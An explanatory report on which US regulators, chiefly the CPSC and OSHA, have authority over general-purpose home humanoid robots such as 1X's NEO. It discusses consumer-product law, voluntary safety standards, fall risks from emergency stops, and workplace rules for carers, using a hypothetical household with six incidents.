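# Which regulator is responsible when a general-purpose robot enters the home

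## What is a general-purpose home robot, and why does it not fit one regulator?

A general-purpose home robot is a mobile machine with arms or hands, sold or rented for household use, whose tasks depend on its user and its software rather than a fixed design. The same robot might load the dishwasher, fetch a walking stick and answer the door, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner does not qualify because it is built for one job. Most current models are humanoids, with a head, two arms and usually two legs, because stairs, doors and worktops suit a body of that shape. They run on embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine.

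Most countries have no dedicated regulator for general-purpose home robots. They have separate authorities for household goods, workplace safety, medical devices and personal data, and a home robot can give each of them a reason to act. When something goes wrong, it is hard to tell which of them has jurisdiction, the legal power to make rules for, investigate or act against a product or firm.

### The machines in late 2026

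The clearest example is NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X. The company opened orders on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month to rent (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Renters commit for six months, so the minimum cost is about $3,000 (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall (1.68 metres) and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a lifting capacity of 154 pounds (70 kg), roughly the weight of an adult, and a carrying capacity of 55 pounds (25 kg). To protect people nearby, the designers wrapped the body in soft polymer, covered the joints so that fingers cannot get caught, and drove the limbs with low-inertia tendons. The page also gives a head injury criterion below 250, a score based on how sharply a head accelerates in an impact.

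That score concerns blows to the head, but a 30 kg robot can hurt people in other ways. When NEO walks into someone at its normal speed of 1.4 metres per second, it carries about 30 joules of energy. If it topples from standing, it releases about 250 joules by the time it reaches the floor, roughly eight times as much (assuming its centre of mass is at half its height). Merritt noted that NEO sometimes falls over. Padding softens the impact but does not reduce the robot's weight.

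NEO can do less without help than its hardware suggests. Jang and colleagues promised that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. For a chore it does not know, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. Merritt reported that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously in a test for the Wall Street Journal. YugaTech added that it took two minutes to fold a shirt and needed guidance to close a dishwasher.

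Those observations date from the launch, and the field changes quickly. By July 2026 NEO had hands with touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, still thought it lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. In November, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) described the wider field similarly in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, writing that general-purpose AI models have become strikingly good at running robots, but that versatile robots themselves "remain glitchy".

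NEO has probably not reached paying households yet. 1X took bookings for 10,000 robots in five days, but a booking needs only a refundable $200 deposit. In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced full-scale production and said the first robots were going to the company's own staff for testing in their homes. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise of deliveries before the end of the year. 1X may have made a first delivery since then without announcing it. Rentals are due to ship later than purchases.

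Its rivals seem no closer. Figure AI, another American company, unveiled the laundry-folding Figure 03 shortly before NEO went on sale, but Ulanoff reported at the time, in *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, that the initial release would not be ready for home use. In October, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla now aims to deliver Optimus to customers in late 2027. The Chinese maker Unitree has the price advantage. It launched the R1, a smaller humanoid of about 25 kg, at around $5,900 in July 2025, but it is unclear how many have gone to private homes.

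Humanoid robots are selling quickly, but mostly to buyers other than households. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put worldwide shipments for the first half of the year at more than 22,000. Unitree shipped over 7,000 of these, mainly its G1 model, which is popular in research and education. Entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data together accounted for more than 60% of the total, service and guidance for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. That leaves less than 3% for all other uses, and Counterpoint lists no household category.

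Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. Alongside Counterpoint's number, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from another research firm and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives nearly 25,000 from the market researcher IDC. For the third quarter, 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a news item on a Chinese financial site, reports Counterpoint's figure of more than 16,000, bringing the year's total so far to more than 38,000. Most of the quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. Forecasts for the whole of 2026 range from Counterpoint's 50,000-plus to the 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues cite, and the higher one looks hard to reach from 38,000 at the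 end of September.

Regulators still have some time before these machines are common in homes, but perhaps not much. 1X plans to be able to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027.

### What moves the robot, and why it changes after sale

NEO's movements come from a trained model, whereas an ordinary appliance follows steps that an engineer wrote. Segal (2025), in *1X*, describes Redwood, the version of the model that 1X revealed in June 2025. Redwood uses camera images and a goal expressed in language, such as fetching a cup, to produce movements for the legs, arms and torso together. After each movement, it uses new camera images to produce the next one. Redwood runs on a computer inside the robot, but according to Segal, a language model outside the robot first turns spoken commands into structured instructions.

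Redwood has 160 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. During training, a computer gradually changes these numbers until the model's output resembles the training examples, which for Redwood came from recorded robot demonstrations, including failed ones. The model uses all these numbers, the camera images and whatever the hand can feel to compute how firmly to hold a saucepan, rather than following a rule written by an engineer.

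This is why an update can change more than its developers intended. When 1X trains a better model and sends it to robots already in people's homes, it replaces some or all of the model's parameters but leaves the motors, the casing and the label on the back unchanged. After more training on folding towels, a robot may also hold a pan differently, because the same parameters are used for both tasks. Developers can test for such side effects before release, but only on the tasks and in the kitchens they think to test.

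Updates are also part of what the customer pays for. Jang and colleagues advertised a robot that "grows in abilities with every software update". In a later press release, 1X announced that NEO could now generate and carry out actions across "countless scenarios" using its World Model, software that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. By April 2026 the company was telling customers that the robot was already better than the one it had marketed. An inspector who examined NEO in its launch month would have seen a product that differed from the later one in what matters most for safety, the actions it can take.

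Even a very reliable model will make mistakes in a busy house. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 daily errors if it acted as intended 99% of the time, and would still make one at 99.99%. Most errors would be harmless, such as a dropped sock or a missed light switch, so the number of injuries depends heavily on what the robot is holding and who is standing next to it.

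A person sometimes controls NEO instead of the model. In a booked session, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body, which is called teleoperation. YugaTech reported that remote access needs the user's permission and that lights in the robot's ears change colour while someone is piloting it. The Robot Report said that the owner can close rooms to the robot and that a setting blurs people's faces. The owner can also pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a headset. After an accident, an investigator would first have to establish whether the model, a company employee or a family member was controlling the robot, and only records kept by the robot or the company are likely to settle that.

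### Four ways of assigning a product to an authority

Lawmakers have mostly relied on four facts to decide which authority deals with a product.

The purpose for which a maker offers a product is often the most important factor in deciding which rules apply. Lawyers call this the intended use, or "intended purpose" in EU law, and they judge it by the maker's claims and conduct. A plastic box sold for storing screws and a nearly identical one sold for sorting a patient's daily pills can fall under different rules because of what the maker claims.

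Which regulator is responsible also depends on where people use the product. A household ladder becomes work equipment when it is used in a warehouse, and the employer is then responsible for its condition.

The rules that apply may also depend on who uses the product or is exposed to it. Lawmakers commonly protect children, patients and employees through separate rules, sometimes with a separate authority for each group.

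Finally, a home robot can cause several kinds of harm. A burn, a wrong dose of medicine, a secret recording and a hack call for different expertise, and governments have usually put that expertise in different offices.

For a dishwasher in a private kitchen, the four facts nearly always point to the same regulator. Others may become involved if a wifi-connected model leaks data or a cleaner cuts a hand on the machine at work, but nobody doubts what the machine is. For a home robot, each fact has several values, and some of them change during the day.

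| | Dishwasher | General-purpose home robot |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker says it is for | Washing dishes | Chores, conversation, reminders, and whatever later updates add |
| Where people use it | A private kitchen | A private home that is also a carer's place of work, with an operator elsewhere |
| Who uses it or is exposed to it | Members of the household | Residents, children, guests, care workers and remote operators |
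| What kind of harm it does | Mainly burns, cuts, leaks and fire | Injury, medication errors, loss of privacy and misuse by intruders |

The maker's own claims make it especially hard to determine what a general-purpose home robot is for. 1X offers NEO as a housekeeper, a conversation partner, a help with language lessons and a mobile loudspeaker. Koetsier reported that its staff have also used a NEO head without a body to run a television. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports that the company has suggested elder care as a long-term use, but it is unclear when such a hope becomes a statement of the product's purpose. Location is no more reliable a guide, since 1X already has its robots stocking parts in its own factory, which is a workplace.

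A general-purpose home robot differs from simpler products with many uses because its maker has more control over what it does. A kitchen knife can chop onions, open parcels or wound someone, and it has never needed its own regulator. The person holding the knife decides how to use it, so its maker is responsible for little more than the blade and handle. Much of what a robot does depends on software that its maker wrote, can change overnight, and may at times have an employee override. Phones and computers are a closer comparison, but they don't pose the physical risk of falling on someone.

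When it is unclear which authority is responsible for a home robot, several may claim the same accident and give the maker conflicting orders, or each may reasonably conclude that another should handle it. The second outcome seems more worrying for a new product, because no authority is used to dealing with the product yet.

### One household, six events

In a hypothetical household, an older woman lives with her daughter's family, which includes a small child. A care agency sends an employee on weekday mornings to help her wash, dress and eat. The family rents a general-purpose home robot from its maker, which still owns the machine, updates its software and employs its remote operators. The robot tidies, carries things, helps in the kitchen and brings the older woman what she asks for. The maker advertises it for household chores and companionship, and makes no medical claims.

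Over some months, six things happen.

1. The robot loses its balance while carrying laundry and falls on the child, who breaks an arm.
2. While the carer is helping the older woman out of a chair, the robot swings round with a load and injures the carer's back.
3. The older woman asks for her evening tablet. The robot brings her the wrong pill, and she swallows it.
4. During a booked session a remote operator sees a guest through the robot's cameras and records her. She had not agreed to this and did not know that anyone was watching.
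5. The maker sends out an update overnight, and the robot's grip is weaker the next day. A pan of hot water slips in its hand and nearly falls on someone. Nobody is hurt, and the family cannot tell whether the new software or a worn tendon is to blame.
6. An outsider gains access to the robot through the internet and can see through its cameras and move its arms. The family notices only when it turns its head towards an empty room.

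## What can the US consumer product regulator do about a home robot?

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the US federal agency responsible for the safety of household goods, from coffee makers to lawn mowers. Its main powers come from the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), which probably covers a home robot as easily as it covers a dishwasher. However, the agency can do little before a robot goes on sale, and its strongest powers depend on evidence of a defect, which usually means that somebody has already been hurt.

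### Is a home robot a consumer product?

Under the Act, a consumer product is any article, or component of one, that a firm produces or distributes "for sale to a consumer" or "for the personal use, consumption or enjoyment of a consumer". It can be for use in a home, a school or almost anywhere else. A robot that a family buys meets the first half of the definition. A rented robot can meet the second half, which does not mention a sale, so a maker would struggle to argue that CPSC has no authority over the robots it rents out.

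The regulator's authority could be less clear over robots sold mainly to businesses. The Act's definition of a consumer product excludes articles that firms do not "customarily" produce or distribute for consumers to buy or use. NEO meets the definition because 1X is aiming it at households, even though the company also uses its robots in its own factory. Unitree's G1 is a harder case because it sells mainly to researchers and educators. If an enthusiast took one home and it fell on somebody, Unitree could argue that consumers are not its customary buyers. The Act does not specify how many household sales would defeat that argument.

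The Act's exclusion for medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, is the one most likely to affect home robots. A robot that legally counts as a medical device is not a consumer product under the Act, even if it also does housework. The example family's robot comes with no medical claims, so it probably stays under CPSC's authority. Congress also excluded motor vehicles, aircraft and boats, which home robots don't resemble. In its public guide to other agencies' work, CPSC lists the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for workplace safety and the Federal Trade Commission for business practices, and notes that some products fall under two agencies.

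### Which harms count?

In a speech to the toy industry on 16 February, Peter A. Feldman, acting chairman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), argued that the agency's mission has always concerned physical injury (Feldman, 2026). He said that it has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm, and that it cannot deal with physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". Lawyers use "proximately" to mean that the link between cause and harm is close enough to justify legal responsibility.

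Feldman was talking about toys with chatbots inside, in a speech rather than a formal rule. The Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, without the word "physical". It also requires the chairman to follow the general policies of the full commission. Still, staff are likely to follow the chairman's view when they choose cases, so it is worth applying that view to the ways a home robot can go wrong.

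If the robot's model misjudges a distance, and the robot turns too fast and knocks someone down the stairs, that is surely harm from the product's operation. The mistake lies in the model's parameters, but a moving arm causes the injury. The answer changes if the robot only talks. If it tells a resident that two cleaning products are safe to mix and the fumes injure her, the injury is physical, but it results from words, and Feldman said that CPSC is "not a content regulator". A robot that hands scissors to a toddler who asks for them is an intermediate case, because the child does the cutting. CPSC could reasonably treat this as a failure to guard against foreseeable behaviour, or it could decide that the link between the robot's action and the injury is too remote.

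CPSC's authority is less clear when a remote operator makes a mistake than in the staircase case. If a 1X employee steers the robot's arm into someone's face, the harm is again physical and comes from the robot's operation, but the Act applies to articles, and the employee's carelessness is a fault in a service. CPSC could examine faults in the machine, such as delayed video or the lack of a force limit that the operator cannot override. It has no obvious power over how 1X trains its operators or how long their shifts last.

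The Act's definition of a consumer product expressly includes mobile amusement rides, which a paid operator usually controls, so a product can qualify even if an employee controls it. A maker could answer that Congress had to add a special sentence for those rides because the ordinary definition did not clearly cover them. CPSC would probably win that argument for a robot that works in private homes and runs on its own software much of the time, but no court seems to have considered it.

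A faulty update should fall within Feldman's limit whenever it leads to a burn, a blow or a fall. Investigators usually look for a defect that was present when the product left the factory, but this robot may have been sound until the maker updated it months later. CPSC has already treated software as part of a product's safety. In the 2023 recall of the Onewheel, a self-balancing electric skateboard, the remedy for newer models was an update that warned riders before the board stopped balancing them. If an update can repair a defect, it can presumably introduce one too.

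CPSC anticipated this problem. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the agency held a forum on AI in March 2021, where it used four questions to screen products: whether they contain AI, what the AI can do, whether it affects safety, and whether the product changes over time in ways that alter its safety. An inspector could sensibly ask these questions about NEO, but they impose no duties on 1X.

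### What the agency can do

Companies can sell a home robot without CPSC's permission. Makers of children's products must have them tested by an independent laboratory, but that duty covers only products designed mainly for children of 12 or younger. In March, Ingold (2026) noted in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that CPSC had finalised no mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI, and the agency does not appear to have proposed one since.

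CPSC could write such a standard, but Congress made the process demanding. The agency must publish its proposal with an analysis of the expected benefits and costs. Before adopting a final rule, the commissioners must make findings about the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them, and the rule's effect on their price and availability. They must also find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that the rule is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk. The commissioners must consider the special needs of elderly and disabled people. For a home robot, those needs could support either a stricter or a looser rule, because these customers may be the easiest to injure and may also gain the most from the help.

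These requirements are hard to meet for humanoids because almost no private homes have one. With almost no household injuries to count, the measurable benefit of a rule is tiny, however plausible the danger. The commissioners can also use laboratory tests and other research, but a maker would certainly challenge a rule based on that evidence without injury data.

Even with enough evidence, a CPSC standard could only set performance requirements or require warnings and instructions. It could limit how hard a robot may strike the floor, for example, but could not require wheels instead of legs. CPSC can ban a product only when no feasible standard would protect the public.

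Under the Act, CPSC must also rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own whenever the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to comply. A voluntary standard is a technical specification from a standards body, and makers have to follow it only if a law or contract requires them to. If a standard that meets both conditions appears while CPSC is working on a rule, CPSC may have to drop the rule. For this purpose, a standard exists once the committee responsible for it gives final approval, even if it takes effect later.

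Letting robot makers write the standard has some merit, because their engineers know more about balance control than a small agency does and can revise a standard faster than Congress can revise a law. But makers also have a strong reason to write a standard they can easily pass. CPSC can reject a standard that is too weak if it has the staff and data to show why.

Recalls are the agency's most practical tool. If a robot has a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury, CPSC can order its maker to stop selling it, warn owners and offer a repair, replacement or refund. The maker is entitled to a hearing first, so most recalls are negotiated. The agency gets much of the information it needs for recalls through separate reporting duties. It can also ask a federal court to act against an imminently hazardous product.

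A robot with a permanent internet connection is easier to recall than a toaster. Many owners never see the usual recall notice, but the maker of a connected robot knows where each one is and can slow it down, stop it from carrying hot liquids or switch it off within hours. However, software cannot change physical features such as the robot's weight, and a family that relies on the robot to fetch and carry may resent suddenly losing it.

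Finally, customs officers can refuse a product at the border if it breaks a CPSC rule or has a serious defect. This matters because China makes many of the cheapest humanoids. Ingold lists Unitree's R1 at $4,900, about $1,000 below its launch price. Anyone who imports a consumer product counts as its manufacturer under the Act, so CPSC can pursue an American importer even when it can't pursue the factory. When a foreign seller ships directly to the customer, there may be no American importer to pursue. Feldman called unsafe goods from China, especially those sold online, the greatest single threat to American consumers.

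Online marketplaces may fill some of this gap. CPSC announced on 25 November 2026 that a federal court in Maryland had dismissed Amazon's challenge to the agency (*Newsroom Press Releases*). The dispute arose from an order that treated Amazon as a distributor of goods that outside sellers store in its warehouses, which made it responsible for recalls. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a robot sold this way.

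Since 8 July 2026, importers have also had to file safety certificate data electronically before their goods arrive. The change will help officers pick out suspicious toys and other products covered by a safety rule. It will probably help much less with humanoids, because there is no home robot standard for importers to certify against and, as Feldman stressed, the change creates no new testing or certification requirements.

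### A commission that has just regained its quorum

For much of the past year, CPSC had too few commissioners to conduct business normally. President Trump dismissed three of the five in May 2025, although the Act allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The three sued, but in July the Supreme Court allowed the dismissals to take effect while the case continued. After another commissioner left in August, Feldman was the only one remaining.

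According to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), Karen Sessions took office on 19 August 2026 and Brien Lorenze on 8 September, which restored the quorum. The Act normally requires three members for a quorum, but two are enough when vacancies leave the commission with only three, as they do now.

The lack of a quorum did not stop enforcement. Feldman reported a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, covering 26 million recalled products. These numbers don't measure injuries prevented, but they suggest that CPSC could still act against a dangerous robot. Its resources are modest for the thousands of product types it oversees. According to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*, its last full appropriation was about $151 million, for 2024, and the 2026 budget request would pay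 for 459 full-time employees, down from about 545 two years earlier.

A mandatory standard for home robots seems unlikely in the next few years, unless a serious accident changes the politics. Feldman has promised to withdraw what he called "fear-based rulemakings" and wants industry to set standards for AI products. It is unclear whether any bill in Congress would change CPSC's direction. State lawmakers have started with toys. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)* describes a bipartisan proposal in Maryland, introduced in February 2026, for toys that use machine learning or conversational AI. The proposal would cover only devices marketed to children or used mainly by them, so it would not apply to a housekeeping robot.

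### The standards CPSC could lean on

Because no mandatory rule is expected, voluntary standards matter more than usual. CPSC could use them to decide whether a robot is defective, but they could also be the reason it never writes a rule of its own. Three standards are relevant, and none yet includes a convincing test for falls by two-legged household robots.

The American candidate is UL 3300, a standard from UL Standards & Engagement for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. According to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), the current edition, published in April 2025, covers a product's robotic functions and leaves its other functions to existing standards. A robot with a built-in kettle, for instance, would also have to meet the kettle standard. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making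 Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains that a robot must cause no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The requirements include safeguards for moving around, handling objects and dealing with different classes of user.

It is unclear how well UL 3300 suits a home. UL Standards & Engagement's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) says the standard covers robots intended for use by or near general consumers, which seems to include NEO. But its examples are restaurants, grocery stores and banks, where staff can watch the robot and the floor is mostly clear. The standard's official recognition has so far come from the workplace safety regulator, OSHA. PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* (2025) reports that OSHA authorised the testing company UL LLC to certify products to UL 3300 from 31 December 2025.

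*CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021) records that Dayal and a CPSC colleague attended a two-day meeting at which a task group went through a list of robots and decided which ones UL 3300 should cover. Their attendance may have legal consequences, because the Act requires CPSC to devise procedures for monitoring compliance with any voluntary standard that it helped to develop or whose development it followed. On a plain reading, CPSC should be checking whether makers comply with UL 3300, even though it has never formally relied on the standard.

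The main international candidate is ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The edition in force dates from 2014. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour (ISO, 2014). A household humanoid fits fairly comfortably within those limits.

ISO has been revising the standard. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, dates the start of that stage to 24 July 2025, so the draft had been at that stage for almost a year. Ingold wrote that ISO had updated the standard in 2025, but he may have mistaken the final draft for a published edition. The new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use and include requirements for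 physical contact between robots and people.

The draft revision covers how to identify hazards and assess risks in different situations, but it sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in the article that this is a serious weakness. Some flexibility is defensible because these machines are changing quickly, but two makers could follow the same procedure, reach different conclusions about how hard a robot may fall on a child, and both claim to comply.

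ISO 25785-1 is the only one of the three that ISO is writing specifically for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, but it is for industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also leaves out robots whose travel a remote operator wholly controls. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft, a much earlier stage than the revised ISO 13482. The component maker Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, which points to publication in mid-2028.

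For household robots, the draft of ISO 25785-1 refers makers back to standards such as ISO 13482, but this does little to address falling. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, found that ISO 13482 directs designers to minimise instability and then refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. Those tests were designed for machines that, unlike walking robots, do not have to step to stay upright. The revised edition may improve on this, but a standard without test methods is unlikely to resolve the problem.

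### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

Cutting the power is a simple last resort for most dangerous machines, because a blade slows down or an arm stops moving and people can approach. A wheeled robot is usually safe without power because its centre of mass stays above the area between its wheels. Engineers call this area the support polygon, and an object can stand still without effort when its centre of mass is above it.

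A two-legged robot has a small support polygon, roughly the area under and between its feet, which changes with every step. In the middle of a stride, its centre of mass is often outside that area, so the robot is falling in a controlled way and relies on its motors to put a foot in the right place. Even when it is standing still, its motors constantly make small corrections at the ankles and hips. If someone cuts the power, those corrections stop and the knees may fold. Locking the joints doesn't always prevent a fall, as Prather and Keller point out, because a rigid robot can topple like a statue.

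If NEO fell like a rigid pole from a five-degree lean, it would reach the floor in about 1.2 seconds, leaving little time to react. Its head would hit the floor at around 7 metres per second, five times the robot's normal walking speed. A robot that buckled at the knees would probably land less violently, but it could still trap a small child. NEO weighs 30 kg, less than half the 66 kg average that Prather and Keller give for current humanoids, and it is one of only two in their survey without a hard outer shell.

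Cutting the power may therefore be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the button, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns. The robot needs power to stop safely. Prather and Keller suggest a scale for classifying what it does instead:

| Level | What the robot does in an emergency | What could still go wrong at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every component at once | It collapses on whoever is beside it |
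| 1 | Brakes its joints or otherwise absorbs its energy of motion | It may topple in a rigid pose |
| 2 | Curls up to make itself smaller, whatever is nearby | It may curl up on top of a child or pet |
| 3 | Looks around and moves to a safe position, in some designs on reserve power | The cameras or software may be what failed |
| 4 | Always moves so that a loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby | A narrow kitchen may leave it nowhere safe to fall |

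The higher levels are better but harder to verify. Engineers normally rate a safety function by how often its components are likely to fail dangerously in an hour of use. That works well for a brake or a light curtain. But even when all its components work, a humanoid can fall if a rug slips or a child grabs its leg. The relevant measure is how often the robot recovers in the situations it meets. In September 2025, Prather and Keller found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids. They recommend borrowing from the safety analysis of self-driving cars, in which engineers look for situations that a working system still cannot handle.

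Their report is less consistent on homes. It warns that a falling humanoid could trap toddlers or elderly people, and calls for an accepted safety standard before these machines work near the public. But its list of uses gives the main risks of general-purpose home assistants as privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and functional limits in cluttered rooms, and doesn't mention falls. It lists physical safety separately, under care for elderly and disabled people. A robot in the example household would do both jobs on the same morning, so the stricter treatment seems right.

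### The child's broken arm

Event 1, in which the robot loses its balance while carrying laundry and breaks the child's arm, falls under CPSC's jurisdiction because the family rents the robot for personal use, the maker has not presented it as a medical device, and its operation directly caused a physical injury. This is true whether the cause was a worn joint, a bad decision by the model or a faulty update. If an operator was steering the robot, CPSC could still investigate the robot but would have less authority over the operator.

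It is harder to show that the robot is defective. With no mandatory standard, the fall breaks no specific CPSC rule. Under the agency's regulations, a product can also be dangerous without being defective. Their example is a knife, which has to be sharp to cut. The maker might similarly argue that any two-legged machine will occasionally fall. CPSC would have a good reply if the robot could have stepped away from the child, carried less, or stayed in another room while she was playing, because the risk would then not be an unavoidable result of having legs. A single accident might not be enough to prove a defect. Several similar falls, or records showing that the maker knew about the problem, would make a recall much more likely.

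CPSC could then press the maker to repair the robots, possibly through an update, or to withdraw them. It could not award the family money for the child's injury. The family would have to seek that from the maker or its insurer, in court if necessary.

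## When does the home count as a workplace?

The example household is also the carer's workplace. If the robot injures the carer, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, may have a role alongside CPSC, depending mainly on who employs the carer. OSHA covers a carer sent by an agency, but it has chosen not to cover one the family hires directly. It cannot order the maker to change the robot in either case.

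### OSHA regulates employers

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must protect their employees from serious hazards and follow OSHA's standards. OSHA (1982) explained in a letter that it "does not regulate the products of manufacturers", although market pressure generally leads them to build equipment that complies. In another letter, OSHA (2021) said it was not appropriate for the agency to advise manufacturers on design. Chemical makers are an exception because they must classify the hazards of what they sell, even if none of their own employees are exposed, but robot makers have no similar duty.

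Market pressure probably works well in factories, because a company that buys a hundred robots can refuse a model that would get it into trouble with OSHA. In a private home, the family chooses the robot, and the home care agency that has to protect the carer isn't the maker's customer.

OSHA has also written very little about robots. In August 2026, its *Robotics* page still said that OSHA had no specific standards for the robotics industry, and it listed no guidance on humanoids. The page referred employers to outside standards for industrial robots, but noted that the main international one, ISO 10218, does not apply to consumer products or remotely operated manipulators. Some states run their own workplace safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as OSHA's and can be stricter.

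### Who employs the carer?

OSHA's *Policy as to domestic household employment activities in private residences*, a federal regulation (29 CFR 1975.6), exempts people from the Act's requirements when they privately employ someone in their own home for "ordinary domestic household tasks", such as cleaning, cooking and caring for children. In reply to a consultant's question, OSHA (2001) said the exemption would also include domestic tasks for an elderly member of the household that employs the worker. The example family fits that description almost exactly if they hire the carer themselves.

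The exemption covers only ordinary domestic tasks, so it may not apply when a family pays a nurse to give injections. OSHA adopted it "as a matter of policy" and could presumably narrow it without waiting for Congress. There are decent reasons to keep the exemption, since most families couldn't run a safety programme and few would welcome home inspections, but a robot can injure a carer's back just as badly whoever the employer is.

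The exemption covers householders who employ someone in their own residence, so an agency can't use it. Some agencies, however, only introduce carers to families, who handle the rest themselves. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the handbook for its inspectors, treats control over how people do their work as the most important sign of who employs them, ahead of who pays. An agency that sets the carer's tasks and methods would probably count as the employer even if the family paid the carer. A truly self-employed carer has no employer for OSHA to regulate.

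### What an agency must do about a client's robot

Courts and officials have struggled for decades with workplaces that the employer doesn't control. In *American Dental Association v. Martin* (1993), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld most of OSHA's rule on bloodborne infections but struck it down for sites, such as patients' homes, that neither the employer nor another regulated body controls. Judge Richard Posner wrote that it was unclear whether an employer would have to inspect every private home before sending someone to work there, and that OSHA should have settled this before imposing the rule.

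In early 2000 the Labor Department withdrew an opinion that, according to Relias Media's *Home healthcare providers dodge threatening OSHA bullet*, would have applied all of OSHA's standards and record-keeping rules to anyone providing services in a private home. A home health trade association had argued that the opinion conflicted with the 1993 ruling.

OSHA's guidance on patients' own syringes may be the closest precedent for a robot that a client owns. A home care company asked whether it had to buy safer needles for diabetic patients who would not pay for them. OSHA (2000) answered that the bloodborne pathogens rule does not protect home care employees from syringes that patients buy and use at home. The company still had to provide protective equipment and general training, offer hepatitis B vaccinations, and follow up after any exposure. By analogy, an agency would not be responsible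 for the design or condition of a client's robot, but it would have to prepare its staff to work near it.

Because no OSHA standard covers such robots, the agency's main obligation would come from the Act's general duty clause. It requires each employer to provide "employment and a place of employment" free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has to prove four things to establish a violation, and it might do so as follows if the robot hurt an agency carer:

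| What OSHA must prove | Evidence that might prove it |
|---|---|
| The employer exposed its own employee to a hazard | The agency sent the carer to work within reach of the robot every weekday |
| The employer or its industry recognised the hazard | Complaints from carers, earlier near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), or the maker's printed warnings |
| The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm | The robot could cause a back strain, which OSHA counts as serious harm |
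| A feasible and useful remedy existed | The family could have parked the robot in another room while the carer was lifting |

To establish a violation after an accident, OSHA must show that the hazard existed beforehand and that the employer could reasonably have foreseen it. A home-care agency that did not know about the robot would have a good defence, especially while these machines are rare. The defence would weaken once a carer reported that the robot kept getting in the way.

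OSHA has already applied the clause to an employer whose employee was attacked at a client's home. *Secretary of Labor v. Integra Health Management, Inc.* (2019) concerned a company that sent staff to help people with chronic illnesses get medical care. A client with schizophrenia and a record of violent crime stabbed an employee to death outside the client's home. Integra had not checked his record. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which decides disputes over OSHA's citations, upheld OSHA's citation of Integra. OSHA's proposed remedies included checking clients' histories, warning staff, sending them in pairs when necessary and giving them a reliable way to call for help. None of these required the company to control the client's home or turn the client away.

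A care agency could adapt those measures fairly cheaply. It could ask about robots before the first visit, pass on the manufacturer's warnings, and make the family agree to park the robot whenever the carer is helping someone stand. It could tell carers they may stop work if the robot comes too close.

The agency might object that *Integra* was narrower than this suggests. The OSHRC distinguished the company's staff from cable television technicians, who also enter strangers' homes but deal with the general population. The danger in *Integra* came from the particular clients the company existed to serve, whereas home care does not inherently involve robots. However, the general duty clause covers the place of employment as well as the job, and a robot that moves around the room is part of that place. The objection is weakest when the agency knows the robot is there.

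In the same decision, the OSHRC discussed a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a citation against SeaWorld over trainers who performed with killer whales. SeaWorld could not fully predict the whales, but it could control how close its employees came to them. A care agency is in a similar position with a robot, although it has less control over the room.

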